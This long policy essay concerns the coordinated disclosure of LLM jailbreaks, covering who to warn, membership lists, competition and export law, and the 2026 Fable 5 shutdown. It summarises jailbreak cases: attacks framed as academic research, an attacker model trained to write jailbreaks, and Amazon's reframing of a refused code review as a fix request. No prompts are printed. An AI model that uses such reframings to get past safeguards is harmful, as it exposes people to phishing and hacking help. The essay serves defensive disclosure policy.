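*ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) applied this reasoning to jailbreaks. Owiredu-Ashley, an independent researcher, trained a language model to write attacks and used it against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Each model faced five harmful tasks, with one conversation of up to ten rounds per task. The same three models judged the answers, and a conversation counted as a jailbreak if at least two of them rated an answer as detailed and mostly usable.

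Four of the 15 conversations ended in a jailbreak, three of them in the first round. Two were on Claude, one on Gemini and one on GPT-5.2. For one task, the same general approach worked on both Claude and Gemini, a small example of a cross-model weakness. There was only one conversation for each task and model, so nobody can tell how reliably any of the jailbreaks would work again.

Owiredu-Ashley didn't notify the three companies, reasoning that the successful approaches, such as presenting a request as academic research, were widely known and didn't depend on anything specific to the affected models. The harms were also fairly modest. The models produced a phishing email, a fake academic abstract and a script for flooding a network with traffic, all much less dangerous than help in making a chemical weapon.

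The argument justifies publishing without an embargo, but not without telling the companies. A developer may know that a method exists without knowing that it still works on its newest model. If the method is already public, P is close to 1, so telling another company adds almost no expected harm. By the inclusion rule, even a small benefit is then enough reason to send a message. Owiredu-Ashley could have written to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on the day of publication without delaying anything.

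Owiredu-Ashley also withheld the exact prompts, because ready-made wording could help attackers, but researchers can ask for them. The paper leaves out the descriptions of two of the five tasks as well. Withholding the prompts fits poorly with notifying no one, since prompts useful enough to hide from attackers would probably have been useful to the developers too.

Hiding the prompts may not achieve much, because the paper lists the attacking model among its releases, and anyone who has that model can use it to write new prompts. Owiredu-Ashley built it because ordinary models often refuse to help with attacks. In early trials, GPT-4 turned down about 85% of such requests. Training the attacker took about ten hours on a single high-end chip, and the whole experiment ran in 65 minutes on four. Once tools like this are in circulation, simple jailbreaks will be easy to rediscover.

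Barton-Cooper also used techniques that were already public, but treated the combination as secret. Even publishing the results for each model was risky, since a list of the most vulnerable models could direct attackers to them. Barton-Cooper decided that defenders and the public needed the information anyway.

Barton-Cooper was right to be cautious. The jailbreak worked almost every time on several models, and an attacker who knew each technique might still not have thought to combine them that way. A finder should therefore ask whether attackers already have the working combination before deciding that secrecy is pointless.

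### Pliny's change of approach

Pliny, who had often published jailbreaks openly, was more cautious in July 2026. SecurityWeek reported that in June, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, Pliny had publicly claimed to have got past its safeguards. Anthropic disputed the claim. On June 12 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to the model, and Anthropic shut it off for all customers to comply.

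Pliny's post probably did not directly cause the shutdown, though it may have drawn attention to the model. 0DIN attributes the shutdown to the post, but Anthropic's statement, which Willison reproduces, describes a much narrower jailbreak that somebody had shared with the government. That jailbreak consisted mainly of asking the model to fix flaws in a piece of software. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read the White House's report on the jailbreak, gives a similar account.

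The episode makes L harder to estimate. According to Anthropic, the narrow jailbreak had turned up only minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Yet customers lost access to Fable 5 for almost three weeks. A finder who expects that kind of reaction has a reason to keep even a fairly harmless jailbreak quiet. So does a company, which may call for secrecy to protect its business when its users would be better off knowing.

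In July Pliny claimed to have found a universal technique, but withheld it and invited experts to ask for it. It isn't clear which developers, if any, asked for it or changed their safeguards as a result.

An open invitation spares the finder the work of looking for contacts, and the people who respond will probably want to use the information. But a small developer may never hear of the offer, and the finder still has to check that each person asking is genuine, because an attacker has an obvious reason to ask. Without a publication date, there is also no deadline for a fix. If Pliny's technique works and someone else quietly discovers it, the developers that didn't ask could remain exposed indefinitely.

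## Whether a short list favours large companies

Early warning of a jailbreak helps a company compete as well as protect its users. It can block the jailbreak and prepare a statement before publication day, so it looks safe. Companies left off the list are still exposed that day, and customers may blame them for a weakness that their rivals shared a few weeks earlier. Critics of short lists consider this an unfair advantage for large companies, which are usually the ones on the list.

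Suppose a jailbreak works on 95% of harmful requests to two companies' models. The finder warns one company, waits 45 days, retests both models and publishes success rates of 2% for the warned company and 95% for the other. Readers will conclude that the first company is more careful, although the gap may exist only because the other company wasn't warned. To avoid this, a finder can test every model before warning anyone, publish those results, and label any later results as measured after a warning.

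Leaving a company out can do three kinds of harm:

- **Exposed users.** Attackers can use the jailbreak on the company's model until it catches up.
- **Lost business.** Customers may move to a rival that looks safer, even if no attacker ever uses the jailbreak.
- **Control of the rules.** The companies on the list may come to decide who else can join, which jailbreaks count as serious and when the public hears.

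An early warning protects users, and careful publication of test results limits unfair losses of business, but neither stops large companies from writing the rules.

### Meltdown and Spectre

The best-documented complaint of this kind concerns Meltdown and Spectre, flaws in computer processors that let one program read another's memory. The danger was greatest in cloud computing, where different customers' programs share a machine. Art Manion of CERT/CC told a US Senate committee in July 2018 that the first reports came in June 2017 and that the vendors kept the flaws secret for about six months (Manion, 2018, *Complex Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities*).

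The chip makers Intel, AMD and Arm were at the centre of the process for Meltdown and Spectre, and Microsoft, Google and Apple also had to change their software. Google's researchers were among those who had found the flaws. The cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft knew about them for months, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Cloud companies come together to tackle Meltdown and Spectre*. Intel also told a small group of customers that included Alibaba and Lenovo, according to CyberScoop's *Senators question vulnerability disclosure process after Spectre and Meltdown stumbles*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. The committee later confirmed that Huawei had known early too.

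The companies planned to publish on January 9, 2018, but the news broke on January 2, according to VPSBenchmarks' *What large and small VPS Providers are doing about the Meltdown* (2018). The official disclosure followed the next day. Smaller cloud companies, including DigitalOcean, Linode, OVH, Packet, Scaleway and Vultr, learned of the flaws only then. Those six set up a shared channel to work out what to do. Linode said in *CPU vulnerabilities Meltdown Spectre* (2018) that they had joined forces because the hardware makers had given them incomplete information. Digital Journal reported that Theo de Raadt of OpenBSD, whose operating system also got no early warning, called the process "selective disclosure".

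By January 7 all the largest cloud companies had taken action, and Google had patched its host machines without restarting customers' systems. DigitalOcean posted its first notice on January 3 and finished its repairs 104 days later, on April 17 (Feinblum, 2018, *A Message About Intel Security Findings*).

The late warning doesn't explain all of that delay. Companies with months of notice also released faulty fixes. Intel's fixes made some computers unstable, and one of Microsoft's let any user take complete control of a Windows 7 machine. A small provider may have been wise to wait for better ones. The case is good evidence that exclusion leaves users exposed for longer, but the contemporary accounts include no figures on customers leaving the smaller companies.

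Committees in both houses of Congress wrote to the companies early in 2018. At the Senate hearing that July, the chairman, John Thune, said that only IBM had reported contacting the US government before publication, and that no vendor had asked CERT/CC for help (MeriTalk's *Lawmakers slam private sector for Meltdown and Spectre secrecy*). Intel, which declined to testify, had said that it planned to tell more parties, including the government, but that the news came out days early. Thune called the delays and missing notifications "a big mistake".

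Intel's explanation shows the risk of waiting until the last few days to warn some recipients. As Manion pointed out, Microsoft has a program that warns governments five days before publication. This secret came out six days early, so a warning on that schedule would have come too late.

Manion still judged the process "reasonably successful", because large competing vendors had cooperated and protected many users at once. But Manion thought the vendors had arguably gone too far to prevent a leak, and said that CERT/CC would normally have told more companies. CERT/CC had handled tens of thousands of cases over 30 years, and Manion knew of only "a few leaks" by organisations it had warned. That record supports longer lists, though many of those cases involved few companies and little of interest to attackers. Even with the short list, information about these flaws began to appear in public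 in November 2017.

### Membership, a severity scale and a paid feed

The way AI companies already share jailbreaks could draw similar complaints. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement covers only its members, and a small company with excellent safeguards could still fail to meet the Forum's conditions on scale and funding.

Anthropic's draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks could give large companies influence over which jailbreaks count as serious. Anthropic worked on the scale with partners in Project Glasswing, a group it gave early access to its Claude Mythos model to find and fix software flaws. The group has more than 40 members, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to a ProMarket article by Madhavi Singh on the group's competition risks. Anthropic's post doesn't name the partners that worked on the scale.

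The rating depends partly on what a jailbreak adds to existing tools, so it could work against small developers if companies used it to decide whom to warn. If companies shared only jailbreaks rated medium or higher, one that the large developers had already blocked might score too low to share with a small developer whose weaker model it still broke. The scale is still a non-binding draft, and Anthropic has invited comments from outside the industry. Small developers could ask Anthropic to add a measure of how many companies a jailbreak affects.

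0DIN, which Mozilla founded in 2024, pays finders up to $15,000 for a jailbreak and sells early access to the results through a subscription feed. Users with a free account can see details such as which models a jailbreak affects, but only paying customers can see the prompts and the models' answers. In *Public Disclosures*, 0DIN lists 92 public reports and 790 hidden ones, and promises customers "hundreds of days of early access".

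One of these reports covers a jailbreak that affected 11 models from six companies, including Alibaba, Mistral and OpenAI. The finder disclosed it in August 2025, and 0DIN published a summary 358 days later but kept the full prompts for customers. There are exceptions, such as another report that 0DIN opened to everyone because it had released a related test in free scanning tools from NVIDIA and Microsoft.

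The feed favours companies that can pay, but a small company can subscribe without being a member of a club. Under its terms, 0DIN also tries to send affected developers an overview, and they can ask for the full report on their own flaw. The terms mention no charge for this. The companies most likely to need a subscription are those that 0DIN didn't identify as affected, such as a developer whose model it never tested or an API provider running somebody else's open-weight model.

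The terms favour large developers more directly in the timing of publication. 0DIN publishes a model flaw once it judges that the flaw no longer materially affects "mainstream models", so a less popular model could still be vulnerable at that point.

Paying for access doesn't show that a customer can fix anything. 0DIN's launch text on the Product Hunt page *0DIN.ai Threat Intel* recommended the feed to both offensive and defensive users. Offensive users can include testers whom companies hire to attack their own systems, but each of them could also leak the prompts.

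The Zero Day Initiative, which buys ordinary software flaws, has a safer way to give customers a head start. Under its *Disclosure Policy*, it may send them protective filters when it notifies a vendor. 0DIN already writes detection rules for jailbreaks. It could give those rules free to any API provider and still charge for the prompts, though a rule might reveal part of the jailbreak it detects.

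### What competition law allows

Sharing safety information between competitors can raise legal questions. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat the worst kinds, such as price fixing, as automatically illegal. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) explains that courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They would probably judge a private exchange of jailbreaks this way if the companies kept it to security and didn't discuss prices or product plans.

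Section 1 applies to agreements, so a finder who independently decides to warn four companies and not a fifth is unlikely to break it. The risk is greater for companies that agree among themselves to share warnings and keep a rival out. Singh argues that a court might see Project Glasswing as this kind of collective refusal to deal with outsiders. Google, for example, can use Mythos to secure its browser before rival browser makers get the same chance. The tool Glasswing shares is worth far more than a warning about one jailbreak, but regular warnings could add up to a similar advantage.

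US companies have little official guidance on where the limits are. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and opened an inquiry into new ones in February 2026. A group of companies can still describe its plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which sets out the department's view. Singh suggests using these letters to limit exchanges to security and to stop a group's best practices from becoming barriers to entry. A letter makes later enforcement much less likely but doesn't rule it out.

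The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 also contains an antitrust exemption for sharing information about cyber threats. Felstead thinks its wording might cover some exchanges between AI developers, but would prefer Congress to mention AI expressly. The exemption seems more likely to cover information about a jailbreak that gets help with hacking than one that gets help with biological weapons. Congress gave the act an expiry date, so companies would need to check that it is still in force before relying on it.

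Proposals for a broader antitrust exemption have met with suspicion. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for rivals to be allowed to coordinate a slowdown in AI development. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, responded that companies seeking both regulation and an exemption were "asking for barriers to entry" (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of a panel of antitrust experts opposed an exemption, though many wanted guidance. One panellist warned of a long history of industries "setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications".

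Those objections concern agreements to slow down or delay products. An embargo on a jailbreak is much milder, because it restricts what companies say about one flaw for a few weeks, not what they sell. The warning about standards is more relevant, since it applies to any group of large companies that decides which safeguards a newcomer must have before it can receive warnings.

The venture capital firm a16z (2026), which invests in start-ups and so has an interest in the outcome, proposed a compromise to the two agencies. Its proposal would legally protect companies that share information about AI misuse, except those with market power in highly concentrated industries. If the agencies agreed, sharing jailbreaks might be legally riskier for the largest developers than for small ones. The large developers might then share less with anyone, which would leave more users exposed.

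### When being left out does little harm

When a large developer fixes a closed model, the fix also protects the customers of companies that resell the model, so a reseller doesn't need its own warning to be safe. The reseller may be embarrassed if it can't answer customers' questions about the jailbreak on publication day, but a short notice from the developer the day before would prevent that.

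Some small providers have no safeguards to repair. If a model already answers harmful questions asked plainly, a jailbreak gives an attacker almost nothing new. A finder can check by asking the same questions without the jailbreak. The finder should still tell the provider the results, which may persuade it to add a filter, but the provider doesn't need a secret copy of the prompt for that.

The companies with the best complaint about being left off a short list are those that have working safeguards of their own and no supplier that can repair them. They include small developers that train their own models and API providers that put filters around open-weight ones. Mistral and Cohere were in this position when Microsoft found Skeleton Key, and Microsoft warned them, giving them the same chance to make repairs as Google and OpenAI.

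### Admission by published criteria

Open-source software has a private mailing list that small organisations can join under public rules. The security project Openwall runs the list, linux-distros, for people who maintain Linux distributions, which are versions of the Linux operating system packaged for users. Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists* names 20 members, including Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle as well as volunteer projects such as Debian, Gentoo and Arch Linux.

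Openwall (2017) published the list's admission criteria in June 2017, and there are now nine. A distribution must be actively maintained and have users outside its own organisation. If it only repackages another distribution, it must show that membership would speed up its fixes. It also needs at least a year's public record of releasing fixes within ten days of a flaw becoming public. Its representatives must take part in public security discussions, use encrypted email, accept the list's policy and contribute work. At least one representative must be vouched for by a current member or by an independent person long active on Openwall's public security list.

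None of the criteria depend on revenue or number of users. In 2023 somebody from one of China's largest cloud providers asked how to join, and Solar Designer (2023) replied in *How can I join the linux-distros mailing list and become a representative?* by pointing to the same published rules. Openwall discusses requests in public, so applicants can see the objections and answer them. Before the criteria were written down, a small distribution called Qlustar discussed at length on the oss-sec mailing list whether its membership would benefit its users enough.

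Members may use a report only to fix the flaw for their distribution's users or, in rare cases, to protect infrastructure essential to those users' security. They can't pass it to customers or to the rest of their own company, so Amazon's Linux team couldn't use the list to give Amazon's other products a head start. A member that leaks a report must tell the list urgently, investigate, and say what it will change. Members also share the routine work. Amazon watches public channels for leaks, and Ubuntu reviews and tests proposed fixes.

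An embargo on the list may last at most 14 days, and Openwall prefers fewer than seven. The person who reported the flaw must then publish enough detail for non-members to fix it, but in most cases may hold back attack code for up to 30 days. These rules limit the advantage any member can gain.

The 14-day limit wouldn't transfer easily to jailbreaks. Openwall asks finders to consider telling the software's developers first, so that a fix is ready by the time they tell the distributions. A cross-model jailbreak has no shared fix, and two weeks may be too short for a company that has no filter yet. A jailbreak is also harder to describe without giving attackers a working method, since the method is often just a way of phrasing a request.

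Several of the admission criteria would suit AI companies with small changes:

| Rule for linux-distros | Possible rule for AI companies |
|---|---|
| Has users outside its own organisation | Offers a model to outside users |
| Has a year's record of prompt fixes | Has a record of blocking published jailbreaks promptly, which outsiders can check by retesting |
| Does more than repackage another distribution | Controls its own model or filters, so it can act without waiting for a supplier |
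| Uses encrypted email | Uses encrypted email and has staff who read reports every working day |
| Shares reports only with people working on the fix | The same, with sales and marketing staff expressly excluded |
| Contributes work to the list | Helps test fixes, or checks whether a jailbreak works on related models |

Requiring a year's record would shut out new companies, which may have capable models within months of starting. A coordinator could test them another way, such as by sending them a jailbreak that has just become public and timing how long they take to fix it. Vouching is also riskier in AI, because existing members might be asked to approve a direct competitor. An independent researcher or coordinator should be able to vouch instead, as an outsider can for linux-distros.

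Any set of membership rules will still exclude some companies. Linode and DigitalOcean wouldn't have qualified for linux-distros merely by running Linux for their customers, because the list is for organisations that make a distribution. An AI list would need to admit API providers explicitly to avoid the same gap. But if the rules are published, a company that doesn't meet them knows what it has to change, and rivals that apply them consistently should find it easier to defend themselves against an accusation of boycotting a competitor.

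## Developers in other countries, and governments

DeepSeek and Moonshot could probably meet admission criteria like these, since both offer models to outside users and control the filters on their own services. But a warning to a Chinese developer may also reach the Chinese government, even if the developer has a good record of repairs. Finders also have to decide whether to tell governments directly. Doing so went badly in one American case in June 2026.

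### The case for telling Chinese developers

People use Chinese open-weight models far outside China. The first customers of Cursor's Composer 2 were using a model built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 without knowing it. An attacker in one country can also use a jailbroken model against victims in another, so not warning Moonshot wouldn't confine the danger to China. Barton-Cooper's jailbreak worked on nearly every request to Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, so Moonshot and DeepSeek had more to fix than most developers.

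Finders have warned Chinese companies without any known harm. CERT/CC told DeepSeek and OpenAI on the same day, and the Italian team wrote to three Chinese developers about its jailbreak poems. The lack of known harm is weak reassurance, though, because a government agency that obtained a jailbreak this way would have no reason to reveal it.

The main argument against warning developers in other countries is that Chinese law requires companies to report software flaws to the state. Because of this risk, Microsoft stopped giving sample attack code to members of its sharing program in countries with such laws.

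### What China's 2021 rules require

China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), Cyberspace Administration and Ministry of Public Security issued the rules in July 2021. The rules took effect that September, and Digital Policy Alert's *Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities* lists them as still in force. *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (Duan and Xie, 2021) sets out what each group has to do.

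| Who | Duty to tell the government | Other main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Providers of hardware or software | File the flaw with MIIT's platform within two days | Verify and repair it; tell affected suppliers and customers |
| Network operators | None listed | Verify and repair flaws in their own systems |
| People who look for, collect or publish flaws | Report to two ministries if they want to publish before a fix | Keep unpublished details from anyone abroad except the product's provider |
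| Everyone else | Encouraged to report | Don't exploit flaws or trade in them illegally |

In an early account, *Chinese government issues new vulnerability disclosure regulations*, Paganini (2021) wrote that researchers themselves had to report serious flaws within two days. Duan and Xie read that deadline as binding only the provider. But according to Mok (2021), in *Provisions for the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*, the provider's duties begin when it discovers a flaw or somebody informs it of one. So if the rules cover jailbreaks, emailing DeepSeek about one starts the company's two-day deadline.

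It isn't clear that the rules cover jailbreaks. They concern security vulnerabilities in network products, and Duan and Xie's summary doesn't mention AI models. A chatbot app is software, and getting past its safeguards is a security problem in the everyday sense. But *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023) describes software vulnerabilities as flaws in code, and a jailbreak exploits what a model learned in training. DeepSeek made a similar distinction in its reply to CERT/CC. If it applied the same reasoning to the rules in China, it would not report jailbreaks under them.

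A cautious company might file anyway. The fines are small for a large developer, at 50,000 to 500,000 yuan (roughly $7,000 to $70,000), and apply only if the company refuses to correct the problem or the consequences are severe. The treatment of Alibaba Cloud is probably a stronger incentive. In late 2021 one of its engineers found Log4Shell, a severe flaw in the free logging software Log4j, and reported it to the foundation that maintains Log4j. Chinese regulators then suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud because it hadn't reported the flaw to them, according to a ZDNet article that Cary and Del Rosso cite.

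On Duan and Xie's reading, the two-day deadline wouldn't have applied to Alibaba Cloud, because it wasn't the provider of Log4j. But Cary and Del Rosso infer that companies must also report flaws they find in other people's code. If they are right, a Chinese developer that received a cross-model jailbreak might feel obliged to report what it had learned about Claude or GPT as well as its own model.

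The rules also affect finders in China. Schneier (2021), in *China Taking Control of Zero-Day Exploits*, pointed out that they can still tell a foreign company about a flaw in its own product. A researcher in Beijing could therefore warn OpenAI and Google separately about a jailbreak that works on both companies' models. But if the rules cover jailbreaks, the researcher couldn't ask CERT/CC or Britain's AISI to coordinate, because both are overseas organisations that don't provide the product.

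### What a Chinese agency could do with a jailbreak

Cary and Del Rosso found that MIIT has to share the reports it receives with the police ministry and with China's national emergency response centre. Partners with access to the centre's own database include the Beijing office of a bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. Another partner is a military contractor that has been linked to the hack of the American health insurer Anthem. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) concluded that the Ministry of State Security conducts espionage using flaws submitted to the government.

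There is less evidence on how much the 2021 rules have added. In 2022 Microsoft reported that Chinese hacking groups were using more previously unknown flaws, and called this a likely result of the rules. Cary and Del Rosso thought this fitted China's past behaviour, but cautioned that less than a year of data was too little to establish a trend. The security ministry also has other sources. Cary and Del Rosso counted 151 companies that together give it at least 1,955 flaws a year.

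A jailbreak is less useful to a spy agency than most software flaws that can let it into someone else's computers, because a jailbreak only makes a model more helpful. An agency that wants help from DeepSeek's model can download it and remove the safeguards. The jailbreak gives the agency something new only if it also works on a closed model better than any the agency can run itself.

Barton-Cooper's jailbreak didn't work on the newest Claude models tested, but it worked on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and an agency might have found Gemini's help with cyberattacks useful until Google fixed the weakness. The same prompt worked on the Chinese models, so a finder couldn't fully warn those models' developers without revealing how to break Gemini. The finder could leave Gemini's name out of the report, but an agency would probably try the prompt on it anyway.

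So the objection is strongest when a jailbreak works on a leading closed model whose developer hasn't finished a fix. After the fix, passing the jailbreak to the Chinese state does little harm, and the case for protecting users of Chinese models is as good as before. Before sending any details, a finder can also ask a Chinese developer whether it treats jailbreaks as reportable under the 2021 rules.

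### Whether US export controls allow a warning

An American finder also has to check whether US export rules restrict what they can send to a developer abroad. The rules cover technical information as well as goods, and foreign organisations on the Commerce Department's Entity List can receive most controlled items only under a licence. The department added Z.ai, then called Zhipu, to the list in January 2025. Z.ai makes GLM-5.2, one of the models on which Barton-Cooper's jailbreak sometimes worked.

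The rules exempt published information, meaning information that anyone can get and pass on freely. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* traces the exemption to the free-speech values of the First Amendment. The exemption can't cover a jailbreak under embargo, because the recipients have agreed to keep it secret. An American who finds a jailbreak could therefore publish it for anyone to read, including Z.ai, but might need a licence to send it to Z.ai privately a month before publication.

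Falling outside the exemption doesn't by itself make a jailbreak a controlled item. The Commerce Department has usually treated a release of technology as handing over something like source code, according to the Harvard Law Review essay, and has said that potential access alone isn't enough. A prompt contains none of the model's code or parameters, but the model's answers could be a bigger problem. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested that an AI output might count as controlled technology if it contains information needed to develop a controlled item. On that theory, sending a report with working attack code or weapons instructions is riskier than sending the prompt alone. A developer usually doesn't need the answers in the report, because it can reproduce them itself.

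Export controls have accidentally restricted security warnings before. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export control agreement among more than 40 countries, added controls on "intrusion software". The wording was so broad that it covered vulnerability disclosure, according to Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. Its author, Katie Moussouris, helped renegotiate the text, and the negotiators eventually won exemptions for defensive work. Those exemptions don't automatically remove the separate licence requirement for a company on the Entity List.

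Such uncertainty can reduce reporting even where the law allows it. Cary and Del Rosso cite an earlier Atlantic Council study which found that certain foreign firms reported far fewer vulnerabilities after the US put them on the Entity List. Those firms were sending reports, not receiving them, but a cautious lawyer at an American university might similarly advise against reporting to a listed developer. The finder can check whether a developer is on the list. If it is, the safe choices are to get legal advice early or to send the jailbreak on publication day, when the exemption applies.

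### European developers

None of these problems arises with Mistral, the main European developer in the cases described earlier. CERT/CC, Microsoft and the Italian team all warned it. European law also imposes reporting duties, but they depend on harm or misuse, whereas the Chinese deadline starts as soon as a company knows of a flaw.

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. A serious incident involves harm such as a death or a major disruption of critical infrastructure, so a researcher's successful test doesn't qualify. The voluntary code of practice for these models sets deadlines of two to 15 days for a first report, depending on the type of incident.

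The Cyber Resilience Act, a separate EU law on the security of digital products, has a much shorter deadline. Since September 11, 2026, companies it covers have had 24 hours to give an early warning of a flaw that attackers are already exploiting, as *Policy Pulse* noted. It is less clear how the law applies to a model available only over the internet. If it does apply, a private warning could indirectly trigger the 24-hour deadline, because a developer that searched its records after receiving a jailbreak might find that someone had already used it.

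Both laws apply to companies that sell in the EU, wherever they are based, so OpenAI has much the same duties as Mistral. The laws therefore give a finder no reason to treat a European developer differently from an American one.

### How a report about Fable 5 became an export ban

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. It uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to selected partners because of its hacking ability, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards. The US government, AISI and private testers helped look for weaknesses in those safeguards before the launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

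Within two days, researchers at Amazon had found a way past some of the safeguards. Moussouris, who read their report at Anthropic's request, says they used software with known or deliberately planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to fix it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its answers into scripts for testing the repairs.

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the finding. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call arranged for another purpose. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who heard about it the same day. Jassy added that the cyber abilities of other companies' leading models were also a concern. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan,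 2026) attributes a different account to Politico, in which the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. At least five other companies called officials on the evening of June 11 and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

Officials had the National Security Agency look at Amazon's findings and felt they had "proof", according to *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026). On June 12 they pressed Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes, without explaining the threat. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including Anthropic's foreign staff. The company couldn't check its users'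 nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone.

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power, which dates from 2018. Export lawyers doubted that the power applied, because users receive a model's answers, not the model itself. A lawsuit filed on June 23 made a similar argument.

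On June 26 Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the controls on Mythos 5, but not from those on Fable 5 (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). On June 30 the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to Sobhan (*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026), Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate on protocols for future models, and report malicious activity to the government. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls.

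### The administration's account and Anthropic's

The administration blamed Anthropic's response more than the jailbreak itself. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the government had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and had acted reluctantly after he refused. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Fox Business, 2026) quotes a senior official on the company's "recklessness" and reports that the jailbreak had opened up the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports suspicions that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said the White House hadn't raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak.

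People close to Anthropic denied that it had refused to fix anything and said officials had given it no details. The company and the administration broadly agree that Anthropic thought the finding was minor and kept the model online until the order came. The main technical dispute is about how much the jailbreak let people do.

Anthropic has the better evidence on whether other models could do what Fable 5 did. It later reported that several weaker models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code to show how an attacker could exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do that too, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but Moussouris also thought other capable models would behave the same way. So did Alex Stamos, a former head of security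 at Facebook, who had spoken to technical staff involved in the dispute. He organised an open letter against the controls, and nearly 150 security leaders signed it, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*.

The comparison shows that weaker models could do what Fable 5 did in Amazon's examples, but the same method might have gotten Fable 5 to do more on harder targets. Anthropic says the method exposed no ability unique to Mythos-class models. The government hasn't published the NSA's assessment, so outsiders can't compare it with Anthropic's claim.

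Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, defended the decision before a House committee in July. He said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) as the office that makes such assessments (S&P Global, 2026). According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the repair and agreed that both were extremely strong. If so, it is hard to see why the original safeguards justified a ban.

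### Naming one company for what many models do

Amazon's researchers tested three models, all Anthropic's, so their report couldn't show officials that GPT-5.5 would have done the same thing, and Jassy's general remark about other companies' models was no substitute for test results. Anthropic made the comparison itself, but by then officials were already demanding that it withdraw the model.

Taking Fable 5 offline did little to stop attackers from getting this kind of help. They could use GPT-5.5, which stayed on the market, or download Kimi K2.7, which no US order can recall. Meanwhile, defenders lost a tool for finding and repairing flaws. The politician Al Carns said that British hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable 5.

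A government can have a good reason to treat one model differently. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they were less capable than Mythos. That is a reasonable argument about the damage a serious jailbreak of Fable 5 could do, but a poor reason to act on a jailbreak that gets the same help from Fable 5 as from weaker models.

A finder can reduce this risk by running the same requests on several companies' models, with and without the jailbreak, before approaching any government. The finder should put the results at the top of the report, because a minister or chief executive may read no further. If a weaker public model gives the same help without a jailbreak, the finder should say so plainly.

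Amazon told Anthropic and the White House about its method within two days of the launch, and there is no sign that the two companies had agreed on how long Anthropic would have to make a repair. By June 30 Anthropic had a new classifier that blocked the method in over 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The repair took three weeks at most, well within the 45 days that CERT/CC allows by default. An ordinary embargo would have given Anthropic time to make it without shutting anything down.

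The case may also make people less willing to report. An Amazon engineer told Fortune that colleagues were joking that their company had "snitched", and Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress warned that AI companies might become less open with the government. Neither shows that anyone has withheld a finding. But a finder who wants a model fixed and depends on it for work now has to consider that telling an official could lead to everyone losing access to it.

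Kessler told the committee that companies now know the government has "tools at our disposal" to limit their models. This could lead developers to answer warnings faster, but it could also lead them to discourage outside testing or to report a rival's weakness to officials before telling the rival.

### Safety institutes

The best argument for telling governments is that some government offices can test a fix. When a company doesn't reply, finders often can't tell what it has done, but AISI and CAISI can try variations on the original jailbreak to check whether the weakness is still there. They could also run the same test on several companies' models, which would supply the comparison missing from Amazon's report. A developer that ignores a stranger's email may also be more likely to answer a government office.

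AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a more serious kind of finding than Amazon's on Fable 5. evidencetrail points out in *The Fix Was In* that no export controls followed, although AISI's finding had been public for more than six weeks when the government acted against Anthropic. The way each report reached the government may explain part of the difference. But Fable 5 was also a more capable model, and Anthropic was already in a bitter dispute with the administration over military uses of its AI.

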